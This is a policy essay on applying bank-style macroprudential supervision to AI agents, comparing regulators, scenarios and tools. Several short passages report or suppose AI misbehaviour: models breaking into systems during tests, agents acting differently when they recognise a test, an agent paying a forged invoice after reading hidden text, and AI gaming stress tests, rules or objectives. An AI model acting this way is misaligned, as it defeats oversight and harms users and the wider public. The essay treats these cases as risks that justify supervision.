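The Bank of England's committee can act faster, but only on subjects that Parliament has listed, and pension funds were not among them. Many of these funds had used borrowed money to invest in British government bonds, a risk the committee had examined in 2018. When bond prices plunged in September 2022, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which lowered prices further. The Bank bought £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral, and regulators required larger liquidity buffers only afterwards. According to the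 Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), these buffers helped the funds come through a smaller fall in bond prices that month.

The Financial Stability Board cannot give orders to anyone. After 2008, its members agreed on a common way to wind down a failing global bank, with shareholders and creditors bearing the losses. When Credit Suisse got into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss government instead used emergency law to arrange a takeover by UBS, backed by public guarantees. The board could only review the decision later. Countries may follow a voluntary agreement for years and then drop it during the kind of crisis it was meant to cover.

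The American, European and British bodies each identified a problem years before anyone fixed it, and none had direct authority over the firms or lenders involved. If a supervisor of AI agents could only study risks and issue warnings, the problems it found would probably also go unfixed for years.

### What authorities can do about AI in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, require them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. It has so far used only the mildest of these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of both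 companies could open that month or in January.

The investigations would concern break-ins by the companies' models during tests, including one at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Commission had sent questions in October and was still assessing the answers. When Constantin (2026) reported on the inquiry that month in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers were already disputing whether the AI Act, which exempts research, applied to these incidents.

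The United States relies on promises from AI companies. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company should apply to its most advanced models: controls on what the models can do, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

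*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to dates. By 31 December, they are to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards in place and aim to have held the first board committee meetings. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord creates no legal duties, and Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest clouds, have not signed it.

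Britain wants an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check the developers, and AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. No other country has yet signed up to the compact.

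In finance, the Financial Stability Board consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" for firms that adopt AI. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said they were not an international standard and it had not written them for the newest risks from advanced models, but they do cover agents. Its report warned that an agent's actions may be "difficult or impossible" to undo, and suggested adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The board released the final guidance in October, still with 12 practices, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026).

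In August, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned about the risks of advanced AI in his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his concern that AI could change the speed and cost of cyber attacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole market, especially because many firms rely on the same few suppliers. He urged firms and suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. AI was still among the risks the board highlighted in October, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

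Apart from that letter, most of this work is microprudential. The accord's auditors will check six companies one at a time, the AI Office enforces duties on individual providers, and the sound practices are for managers of individual financial firms. If all six companies passed their audits but shared a weakness, no auditor would be responsible for noticing it. The Bank of England's committee comes closer to being macroprudential. In March 2026, it asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets because a firm deciding whether to use them may ignore the harm to others, such as more fraud or sharper price movements.

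### A faulty update in three countries

Suppose an American company runs an agent platform used by hospitals in Germany, shops in Britain and a payment company in the United States that serves customers in all three countries. At 9:00 the platform's operator installs a faulty update that stops agents from registering confirmations, so they repeat orders and payments that have already gone through.

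At 9:20 the payment company notices the duplicates and blocks every payment from the platform's agents. This protects its customers' money but also stops the hospitals from paying for medicines, and by noon some wholesalers have stopped delivering. Meanwhile, the British shops have ordered so much stock that their suppliers cannot tell which orders are real.

The platform's operator would probably withdraw the update without waiting for an order. In 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew its defective update after 78 minutes, although repairing the affected computers took days. The difficult decisions come afterwards, when someone has to recognise that the problems in three countries have one cause, get the payment company to let hospital payments through, and decide whose orders to sort out first.

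In December 2026, no authority could do all of this. The AI Office could question the developers of the agents' models, but the fault is in the platform, which the Office can supervise directly only if the same company also developed the model. German health officials could help hospitals find medicines but could not instruct an American payment company. The AI Security Institute could advise the British government.

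The British government plans to pass a bill that would put data centres and managed IT providers under stricter cyber security rules. But the government says the bill's 24-hour reporting deadline applies to serious attacks, and this incident is an accident. Only the operator would have records from all three countries.

### Five possible supervisors

| Supervisor | What it could do that day | What it would lack |
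|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisors with wider powers | Have the payment company exempt hospitals | Knowledge of which medicines are urgent |
| AI bodies with wider powers | Diagnose the fault and tell customers how to restart safely | Authority over payments |
| A council of existing regulators | Combine reports from hospitals, shops and payment firms | Speed, unless one member can decide for all |
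| A new authority | Give the operator and the payment company one set of orders | Experience, and authority abroad |
| An international board | Connect the reports from three countries | The power to order anything |

Financial supervisors already have staff, stress tests and the legal power to demand data, so extending their remit would be the quickest option. The US Treasury already has one AI task that goes beyond finance. Under an executive order, it must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes, according to the consultancy EY. (Mehta proposes a clearinghouse for reports of AI risks.) But officials trained to protect banks might pay most attention to failures that could affect banks. In the example, they would quickly see the duplicate payments but might not hear about the missing medicines until much later.

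AI bodies have the opposite strengths. They understand the technology and can look at every sector, but they concentrate on what individual models can do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that some risks arise only when technologies from several companies interact, and may not appear until a customer uses the system. An AI body would therefore need authority over platforms and registries as well as models. If a testing institute gained such powers, companies that now voluntarily show it their unreleased models might become more guarded, because it could use what it learned to punish them.

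A council would leave hospitals to health regulators and payments to financial ones. It would be cheap to set up, but its members might protect their own authority, and American and European experience suggests that recommendations alone would be too slow. The law could name a lead regulator for emergencies in advance and let it give orders for a day to companies in every member's sector. The council would also need its own staff with the power to demand data from platforms, because otherwise it would know only what its members had noticed and chosen to share.

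A new authority could hold all these powers from the start, but it would take years to create and would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the existing bodies. It could also disagree with those bodies. If the health regulator wanted the platform running again and the new authority wanted it stopped, the law would have to specify whose decision stands.

None of these national bodies could manage the event alone, because the operator is in one country and many of its customers are in others. Bank supervisors handle this problem through colleges, where an international bank's supervisors meet, led by its home supervisor. A college for each major agent platform could agree beforehand whom the operator must call and which services restart first. But a home supervisor might favour its own citizens, and, as with Credit Suisse, nobody could stop it.

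A council with its own staff and a designated lead for emergencies, linked to supervisory colleges for the largest platforms, looks like the best starting point while companies are only beginning to connect their agents. If serious failures kept falling outside every member's remit, legislators would have a stronger case for a new authority and some evidence about which powers it needed.

### Measuring success

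A central bank with a 2 percent inflation target can check every month how far it is from the target, but a supervisor responsible for stability has no comparable figure. Suppose serious failures among agents would occur on average once in 20 years without a supervisor and once in 40 years with one. The chance of going 20 years with no serious failure would be about 37 percent without the supervisor and 61 percent with it, so such a period would be only weak evidence that the supervisor was achieving anything.

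The supervisor could instead report what it can measure, such as the share of hospitals that can work for a day without agents, or the time a platform needs to withdraw a faulty update. But Goodhart observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once officials use it as a target. A platform might rehearse one kind of withdrawal until it was very fast and remain unprepared for any other. The supervisor would make this harder by using several measures and changing some of them without notice.

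The lack of visible success also encourages supervisors to do nothing. Suppose there are signs of a fault with a 10 percent chance of causing $500 million of damage, and halting the platform would cost $10 million. The expected damage is $50 million, so the supervisor should order the halt. But in nine such cases out of ten, the fault is harmless, so the halt achieves nothing and an official who did not order one would look right. In the tenth, the halt prevents the damage, so the public again sees only the cost.

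An investigation after every halt could establish what would probably have happened without it. Supervisors could also be required to explain decisions not to act. The Bank of England's committee already does this for banks, and its March record gives the reasons for leaving the capital buffer at 2 percent. Even so, supervision often becomes lighter in quiet times. The Bank now runs its main stress test of banks' capital every two years instead of annually, and the committee discussed cutting its legal minimum from four rounds of meetings a year to three. Both changes may be sensible, since the committee can still meet in a crisis, but there is no comparable routine for considering what supervisors should do more of.

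### Depending on the companies

A supervisor needs staff who understand advanced models, and it needs data that only the developers and platforms have. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one rating agencies had before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. An AI auditor with six possible clients also has a reason not to upset any of them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". A public body could instead choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on the companies and receive their full reports. It could then compare the reports to find weaknesses that several companies share.

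Companies also pay for research that regulators may use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* discloses that Microsoft funded the work behind it. The paper's argument that regulation should reach further up the supply chain hardly favours a large cloud company, so the funding is no reason to dismiss it. But a supervisor without its own researchers would struggle to tell when a sponsor had influenced which questions were studied.

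A regulator can be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees, without anyone being bribed. Officials who talk mainly to developers may start to share their assumptions, and those who hope to work for a developer later have a reason to be agreeable. Barring officials from joining a supervised company for two years after they leave would reduce this temptation but also deter some of the specialists the supervisor needs. Hiring people from hospitals, shops and other users of agents would also help, because they are more likely to ask what happens when a platform stops working.

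The supervisor also needs some distance from the government, because a minister may hesitate to restrict a successful industry before an election. The Treasury secretary chairs the American stability council, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. At the Bank of England's committee, by contrast, the Treasury's representative attends but cannot vote. That arrangement suits decisions about bank capital, but whether hospitals or shops get their agents back first is a more political choice. Elected politicians could set such priorities in advance and leave officials to apply them when needed.

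### Who answers for a halt

A supervisor that halts a platform stops companies from doing lawful business, and it will sometimes be wrong to do so. MetLife's lawsuit against its designation took more than a year, which was tolerable because the company could keep trading in the meantime. A platform that had to stop for a year would go bankrupt. Courts would therefore have to review halts within days, and an order could expire after 24 hours unless a judge or an independent panel extended it. The supervisor would have to record its evidence and the milder measures it had considered for the reviewers to assess.

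Companies that obey an order also need protection from liability. If the supervisor tells the payment company to release the hospitals' payments and some turn out to be duplicates, somebody will lose money. A payment company that feared paying for the mistake would consult its lawyers first, and the hospitals would wait. The law could shield companies that follow an emergency order, and a public fund could compensate anyone who lost money. The compensation should not come from the supervisor's own budget, because that would give officials another reason not to act.

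Compensation is harder to arrange across borders. The American operator could challenge an American halt in court, but a German hospital that lost its supplies because of that halt might have no right to a hearing there. The members of a college could agree in advance to hear such complaints and share the cost of compensation, but governments would need a treaty to make this binding.

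## Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Even a supervisor with ample powers would fail if the tools it borrowed from banking did not work for AI agents. Banks and agents differ in at least six ways that could stop those tools from working. Most of these differences would rule out only some of the tools, so they are not objections to the whole approach.

### Speed

Financial crises usually build for years. American house prices rose for about a decade before the 2008 crisis, so a supervisor who looked in the right place had time to act. A population of AI agents may give no such warning. A developer can update a model overnight, and by morning thousands of companies may share a new flaw. If that flaw causes a failure, it may be over before anyone has diagnosed it.

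Danielsson (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that financial vulnerabilities take years to build, even if AI makes the crisis itself much faster. Agents could follow the same pattern. A new flaw could be dangerous because hospitals have let go of the staff who used to make appointments, or because companies have let their backup contracts lapse. That dependence on agents takes months or years to develop, and a supervisor can measure it without knowing which flaw will appear.

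Tools that need a human decision during a failure are therefore too slow to help. Designation, limits on shared dependence and spare capacity avoid this problem because they are in place beforehand. Automatic halts can also work if they take effect before the harm is done.

### Opacity

Banks publish accounts that outside auditors have checked, but a population of agents has no accounts, and nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters. Danielsson argued in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that a model's own explanation of its decisions is no substitute.

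Audited accounts reveal less about a bank than they seem to. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England economists, called banks "the blackest of boxes" for investors. It cited a survey in which more than half of investors did not understand or trust the risk weights that banks use to calculate their capital. Agents are easier to examine in one respect, because a supervisor can put copies of an agent through the same situation a thousand times, which is impossible with a bank. However, the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

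Danielsson wants authorities to stop demanding full explanations and collect simpler facts: which models firms use and for what, when the models change, and whether several firms rely on the same supplier. Opacity weakens any tool that depends on predicting what an agent will do, such as a risk score, but it matters much less for a map of suppliers or a spending cap that works whatever the agent tries to do.

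### Ownership

A bank is a single legal person with a licence. If it breaks the rules, the supervisor can fine it, remove its managers or end its business by withdrawing the licence. Responsibility for an agent is divided among several parties. For example, an agent might pay a forged invoice because the model maker trained it to follow instructions, the deployer gave it access to a bank account, the user told it to clear a backlog, and the tool provider's software passed on the forger's hidden text. Punishing only one of these parties would leave the other three unaffected, and might miss the one that could most easily have prevented the payment.

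Regulators in other industries already oversee products for which several companies share responsibility. In aviation, airlines, aircraft makers and repair companies each need their own approval and answer for their own work. Lawmakers could likewise set separate duties for model makers, deployers and tool providers. But no single licence would cover everything an agent does, and no single group of shareholders would lose money whenever the agent caused harm.

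This difference mainly rules out tools that work through one company's balance sheet, such as a capital surcharge. Designation and incident reporting can still apply to whichever company operates an important node. Self-hosted agents and volunteer-maintained protocols are a more serious problem because there may be no company to supervise.

### An adversary who adapts

Bank capital rules treat the state of the economy as the common cause of losses. Recessions don't adapt to get around the rules, so past defaults are some guide to future ones. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee argue that the worst harm from agents is more likely to come from attackers, who study the controls and look for ways around them. The worst attack so far is therefore a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

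An attacker can also choose to strike when the financial system is under stress. Danielsson points out that a cyber attack that is merely expensive on a calm day could deepen a crisis if it stopped payments on a day like 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash. In an invented example, an attack causes 10 units of harm on a calm day and 1,000 on a stressful one, and one day in every 100 is stressful. An attack on a random day then causes about 20 units of harm on average, but an attacker who waits for a stressful day causes 1,000. A hostile state could even create the stress first, for example by spreading a false report that a bank is failing.

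But finance has always had participants who adapt. Speculators attack currencies, and banks rearrange their business to avoid new rules. Some protections also work against any attacker. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, detection has to improve whenever attackers do, while removing a dangerous permission protects against that danger however skilled the attacker is.

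Tools that rely on historical averages, such as insurance premiums based on past claims, fail against an adversary, and fixed, published thresholds become risky. Dividing agents into separate groups and restricting their permissions remain useful. Accidents such as faulty updates also still happen, but unlike attacks, they are not timed to do the most damage.

### No debts and no lender of last resort

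*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) traces every financial crisis to the same three weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush for safety under stress, and complexity that makes firms distrust one another. An agent that books hospital appointments has no debts, so no creditor can force it to sell anything. Much of macroprudential regulation is meant to interrupt forced sales, so a critic could reasonably question its use for such agents.

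AI agents outside finance can still take part in a different kind of spiral. In the earlier example of a provider outage, customers overloaded one backup and then the next. A provider that cannot serve all its customers at once resembles a bank that cannot repay all its depositors at once. But an overloaded computer usually recovers when traffic falls, whereas a bank that has sold its assets cheaply does not get the money back. Leverage limits have no purpose outside finance, and the case for supervision there is weaker where failures are short and reversible. In finance, agents' owners and customers do have debts and deposits, so this difference from banking mostly disappears.

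A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to banks when nobody else will, and its promise to do so can be enough to stop a run. Danielsson adds that such a promise could also discourage AI traders from betting together on a crash. If the central bank has credibly promised to step in once prices fall by, say, 10 percent, the traders have little reason to coordinate on a strategy that makes money only after a fall of 20 percent.

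A central bank can create money to lend in a crisis, but nobody can create computers or pharmacists on demand. In most outages, unlike in bank runs, customers leave because the provider has stopped working, and a promise of support would not restart it. The lack of a lender matters more when companies fear a shortage and reserve computing capacity they do not need, because this can cause the shortage. A guaranteed pool of capacity for essential services would reduce that fear, but only up to the size of the pool. Regulators therefore have one fewer tool than bank supervisors, which makes preparation more important.

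### Rules, judgement and incentives

Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that AI suits microprudential rules better than macroprudential judgement. They judge each task by six criteria. Their argument concerns AI that financial firms and authorities use, so it bears on the wider proposal only indirectly.

| Criterion | Fraud and compliance | Failure of a small bank | Global crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
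| Data to learn from | Ample | Limited | Very rare or missing |
| How far the rules change | Very little | Partly | Completely |
| Objectives | Clear | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Who decides | One authority | Mostly one authority | Many, in several countries |
| Who is responsible | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Cost of mistakes | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

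A typical OECD country has a systemic banking crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. Authorities often learn which data they needed only after the crisis has begun, so collecting more data between crises does not solve the problem.

The objectives are also unknown in advance. The goal "prevent the failure of important banks" doesn't specify who bears the losses. Ministers have to decide that during the crisis, and they may change the law overnight. An AI system cannot reliably pursue a goal that nobody has yet stated. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval wargame. It sank its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre, which its maker had not thought to forbid.

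Finally, the usual incentives do not work on an AI system. Regulators restrain bankers with the threat of fines, prison and lost pay, but AI "does not fear jail or losing a bonus", as Danielsson puts it. The supervisor therefore has to make the firm control its AI. Prosecutors can charge a rogue trader, but a firm whose AI manipulated a market could excuse it as an innocent malfunction and keep the profit.

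The argument about objectives is a good reason not to let AI run the response to a crisis. It is a weaker reason to reject macroprudential supervision because, as Danielsson and Uthemann accept, people also struggle with rare events and conflicting goals. It also counts against relying on the AI overseers that some researchers propose for agent markets, since they might work well for years and then fail to manage a crisis.

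Penalties can partly solve the incentive problem if they influence someone who can change the system or switch it off, just as a fine for faulty brakes influences the car maker. If the law held firms liable for what their AI did, whatever they had intended, blaming a malfunction would protect them much less. This would not help when nobody can find an agent's owner, or when the owner has nothing to lose.

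Fixed rules are the easiest for AI to check, but also the easiest for a firm's AI to get around. Danielsson warns that AI could find forms of borrowing that the rules do not count as borrowing, or adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test while its real risk stays the same. Macroprudential policy is harder to game because its aims shift. A supervisor of agents would therefore need some fixed limits and some people with discretion.

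### Does macroprudential policy work in finance?

The comparison is of little use if the tools don't work on banks. Most of the evidence concerns housing booms, because governments change mortgage rules often enough for economists to compare the results. *House price booms and policy choices* (Fell, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank, combined 2,067 estimates from 81 studies. After correcting for publication bias (the tendency of researchers and journals to publish results that show an effect), it found that tightening policy reduced housing credit growth by an average of 0.037 standard deviations over a year and house price growth by 0.022.

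These effects are small. If the standard deviation of credit growth is 5 percentage points, a tightening lowers growth by less than 0.2 points, say from 8 percent to about 7.8. Another calculation, which Fell considers biased towards zero, showed almost no effect on credit. Limits on how much of their income borrowers may spend on debt payments had a much larger effect. In studies that examined them alone, it was 0.37 standard deviations, or nearly 2 points in the same example. Such a limit acts directly on the decision to borrow, while broad capital rules leave banks free to cut other lending instead.

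The main purpose of bank capital is to help banks survive losses, not to slow housing booms. *Stylised facts on the effectiveness of macroprudential policy* (2023) summarises research closer to that purpose, which found that tighter policy made the worst outcomes for economic growth less likely in advanced economies. However, *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020), which drew on 58 studies, found significant leakages and spillovers, meaning that the policies also had effects beyond their targets. Davis, an economist at Brunel University, linked some tools to greater risk-taking by banks.

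Tightening has clearer effects than loosening. Fell cautions that authorities loosen rules when they expect lending to shrink, so a loosening that prevents a deeper fall can look as if it did nothing. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks with more spare capital sustained their lending better. Macroprudential policy seems to slow borrowing modestly and may make downturns milder. Crises are too rare for researchers to tell how many it has prevented, and none of this research measured failures of shared technology.

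### Haldane's case for simple rules

Some of the difficulty may come from the complexity of the rules. The first international bank capital agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the 2010 version was 616. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators should use simple rules when they cannot estimate the probabilities that a complex rule needs. A dog can catch a frisbee with a simple rule, without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant.

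One study compared two measures of bank strength, the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio. A bank with $4 of capital and $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 percent. The risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value, so if the bank's models reduce the $100 to $40, the same $4 gives a ratio of 10 percent. The study covered about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. The 37 that failed or needed government help in the crisis had previously had about the same risk-weighted ratios as the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

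The ranking reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better. American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have encouraged some to buy riskier assets. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for banks with simpler businesses. But even among these banks, when Haldane and Madouros fitted a five-indicator model to samples of 100 banks and tested it on others, it predicted failures less accurately than any one of the indicators alone.

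A supervisor of agents would have far fewer failures to learn from than a bank supervisor has. That favours a simple measure, such as the share of hospitals that cannot work without one model, over a formula that multiplies several uncertain scores. But a single number is easy to game, which is why Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to give the two bank ratios more equal weight instead of abolishing one. They also wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors, who would be hard to find for agents because nobody has yet supervised agents through a crisis.

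### What Silicon Valley Bank showed

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, before some of the strictest rules applied to it. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, according to MPA's *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure*. Enhanced standards applied from July 2022, after the bank had passed $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve. The 30-day liquidity rule covered banks in its category only if they had more than $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, which is mostly borrowing from other institutions. The bank passed that threshold in December 2022 but did not yet have to comply when it failed, the Federal Reserve reported. Transition periods had let the requirements lag behind the bank's rapid growth, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure*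 (2023).

The same delay could be worse with AI. If a platform's use doubles every six months and new duties apply 18 months after it crosses a threshold, its use will be eight times the threshold when the duties begin. A law could avoid this by starting lighter duties earlier and shortening the transition for fast-growing companies. It should also let the supervisor act on evidence of a platform's importance other than its level of use. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of global systemically important banks, yet the authorities protected all its depositors to prevent a wider run.

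Thresholds were only part of the problem. Supervisors also had evidence of trouble and moved too slowly. The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022, and its managers then adopted less cautious assumptions. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about those they found. GAO (2023) likewise found that regulators had not escalated their actions in time. Once the run began, it was too late for supervisors to fix these weaknesses. On the day the authorities closed the bank, its managers expected to lose more than $100 billion in deposits.

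An independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure is still under way, and Bowman (2026) announced its first results in September 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, these results reassess three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence so far. Bowman said supervisors had known about major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve is now restructuring its supervision. A supervisor of AI agents could have excellent maps and tests and likewise fail to act on the risks they reveal,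 unless certain results triggered action automatically.

### Other systems worth copying

Banking is only one model for managing failures that affect many people. Aviation, public health, electricity and internet security have their own models, and some of these fit AI agents better than banking's does.

| Model | Source of warnings | Fastest response | Adversaries | Spreading failures | Power over participants |
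|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Firms' reports and stress tests | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Partly covered | Central concern | Strong over licensed firms |
| Aviation accident investigation | Accidents and near misses | Days to ground an aircraft type | Not the main purpose | Rarely a problem | Investigators recommend, regulators order |
| Public health surveillance | Clinics, laboratories and samples | Days | Rarely a problem | Central concern | Varies by country, weak internationally |
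| Electricity grid reliability | Continuous measurements | Fractions of a second | Partly covered | Central concern | Strong over grid companies |
| Internet security response | Researchers, victims and software makers | Hours for a known flaw | Central concern | Partly covered | Mostly voluntary |

Aviation is the best model for learning from mistakes. Accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts, and American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA. Regulators can also ground an entire aircraft type, as they did worldwide with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. An AI supervisor might similarly suspend a flawed model for all its users. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after the crashes, and one aircraft's failure seldom causes another's.

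Epidemiologists call the branching ratio the reproduction number and estimate it from samples. Wastewater tests cover even people who never visit a doctor. Samples of website traffic could similarly reveal something about unregistered agents. But honest reporting can harm those who do it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries restricted travel from the region within days.

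Grid operators plan for the loss of any single large component, keep reserves ready and use automatic switches that disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada affected about 50 million people, and in 2005 Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards. A rule that essential services must survive the loss of any one AI provider would directly copy how grid operators plan for the loss of a component. It would not cover a flaw shared by several providers' models. Grid operators also know far more about their power stations than anyone knows about the world's AI agents.

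Internet security specialists assume an intelligent attacker. A researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker in private, allows time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publishes the details. This practice would suit flaws in agent tools and protocols. However, many software owners never install fixes, and correcting a model's behaviour may require retraining, which might not remove the fault.

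Banking's one advantage over all four is that its supervisors have long studied participants who make a crisis worse by protecting themselves, without compensating the others they harm. That experience is most relevant to agents that trade, move money or compete for scarce capacity. For most other agents, methods from electricity and internet security look more urgent while agents with different owners still rarely connect to each other.

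### What transfers and what does not

In finance, most of the tools can still apply to the banks, brokers and funds that use agents. The table below shows what happens to those tools when the aim is to supervise agents in every sector.

| Tool | Does it transfer? | Form it would take, or reason it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Yes | Rank nodes by the damage their failure would do and how hard they are to replace |
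| Mapping of connections | Yes | Begin with registers of shared suppliers and add samples of agents' calls later |
| Oversight of critical third parties | Yes | Include suppliers on which hospitals, shops and other users depend |
| System-wide body | Yes | Give it technical staff, access to data and a lead authority for emergencies |
| Stress test | In altered form | Test agents together and repeat the test after major model updates |
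| Liquidity buffer | In altered form | Keep trained staff and spare computing capacity instead of cash |
| Buffer that rises in good times | In altered form | Require more backup as agents take on more essential work |
| Surcharge for important firms | In altered form | Charge for concentration, or reward providers that become easier to replace |
| Clearing house | In altered form | Use gateways for identity checks and records, and guarantee only obligations with a clear price |
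| Circuit breaker | In altered form | Slow or hold suspicious activity first, and exempt essential tasks from a full halt |
| Capital ratio | No | Bonds and insurance can compensate some victims, but containment has to prevent irreversible harm |
| Leverage limit | No | Agents have no debts of their own |
| Lender of last resort | No | Nobody can create computing capacity or trained staff on demand |
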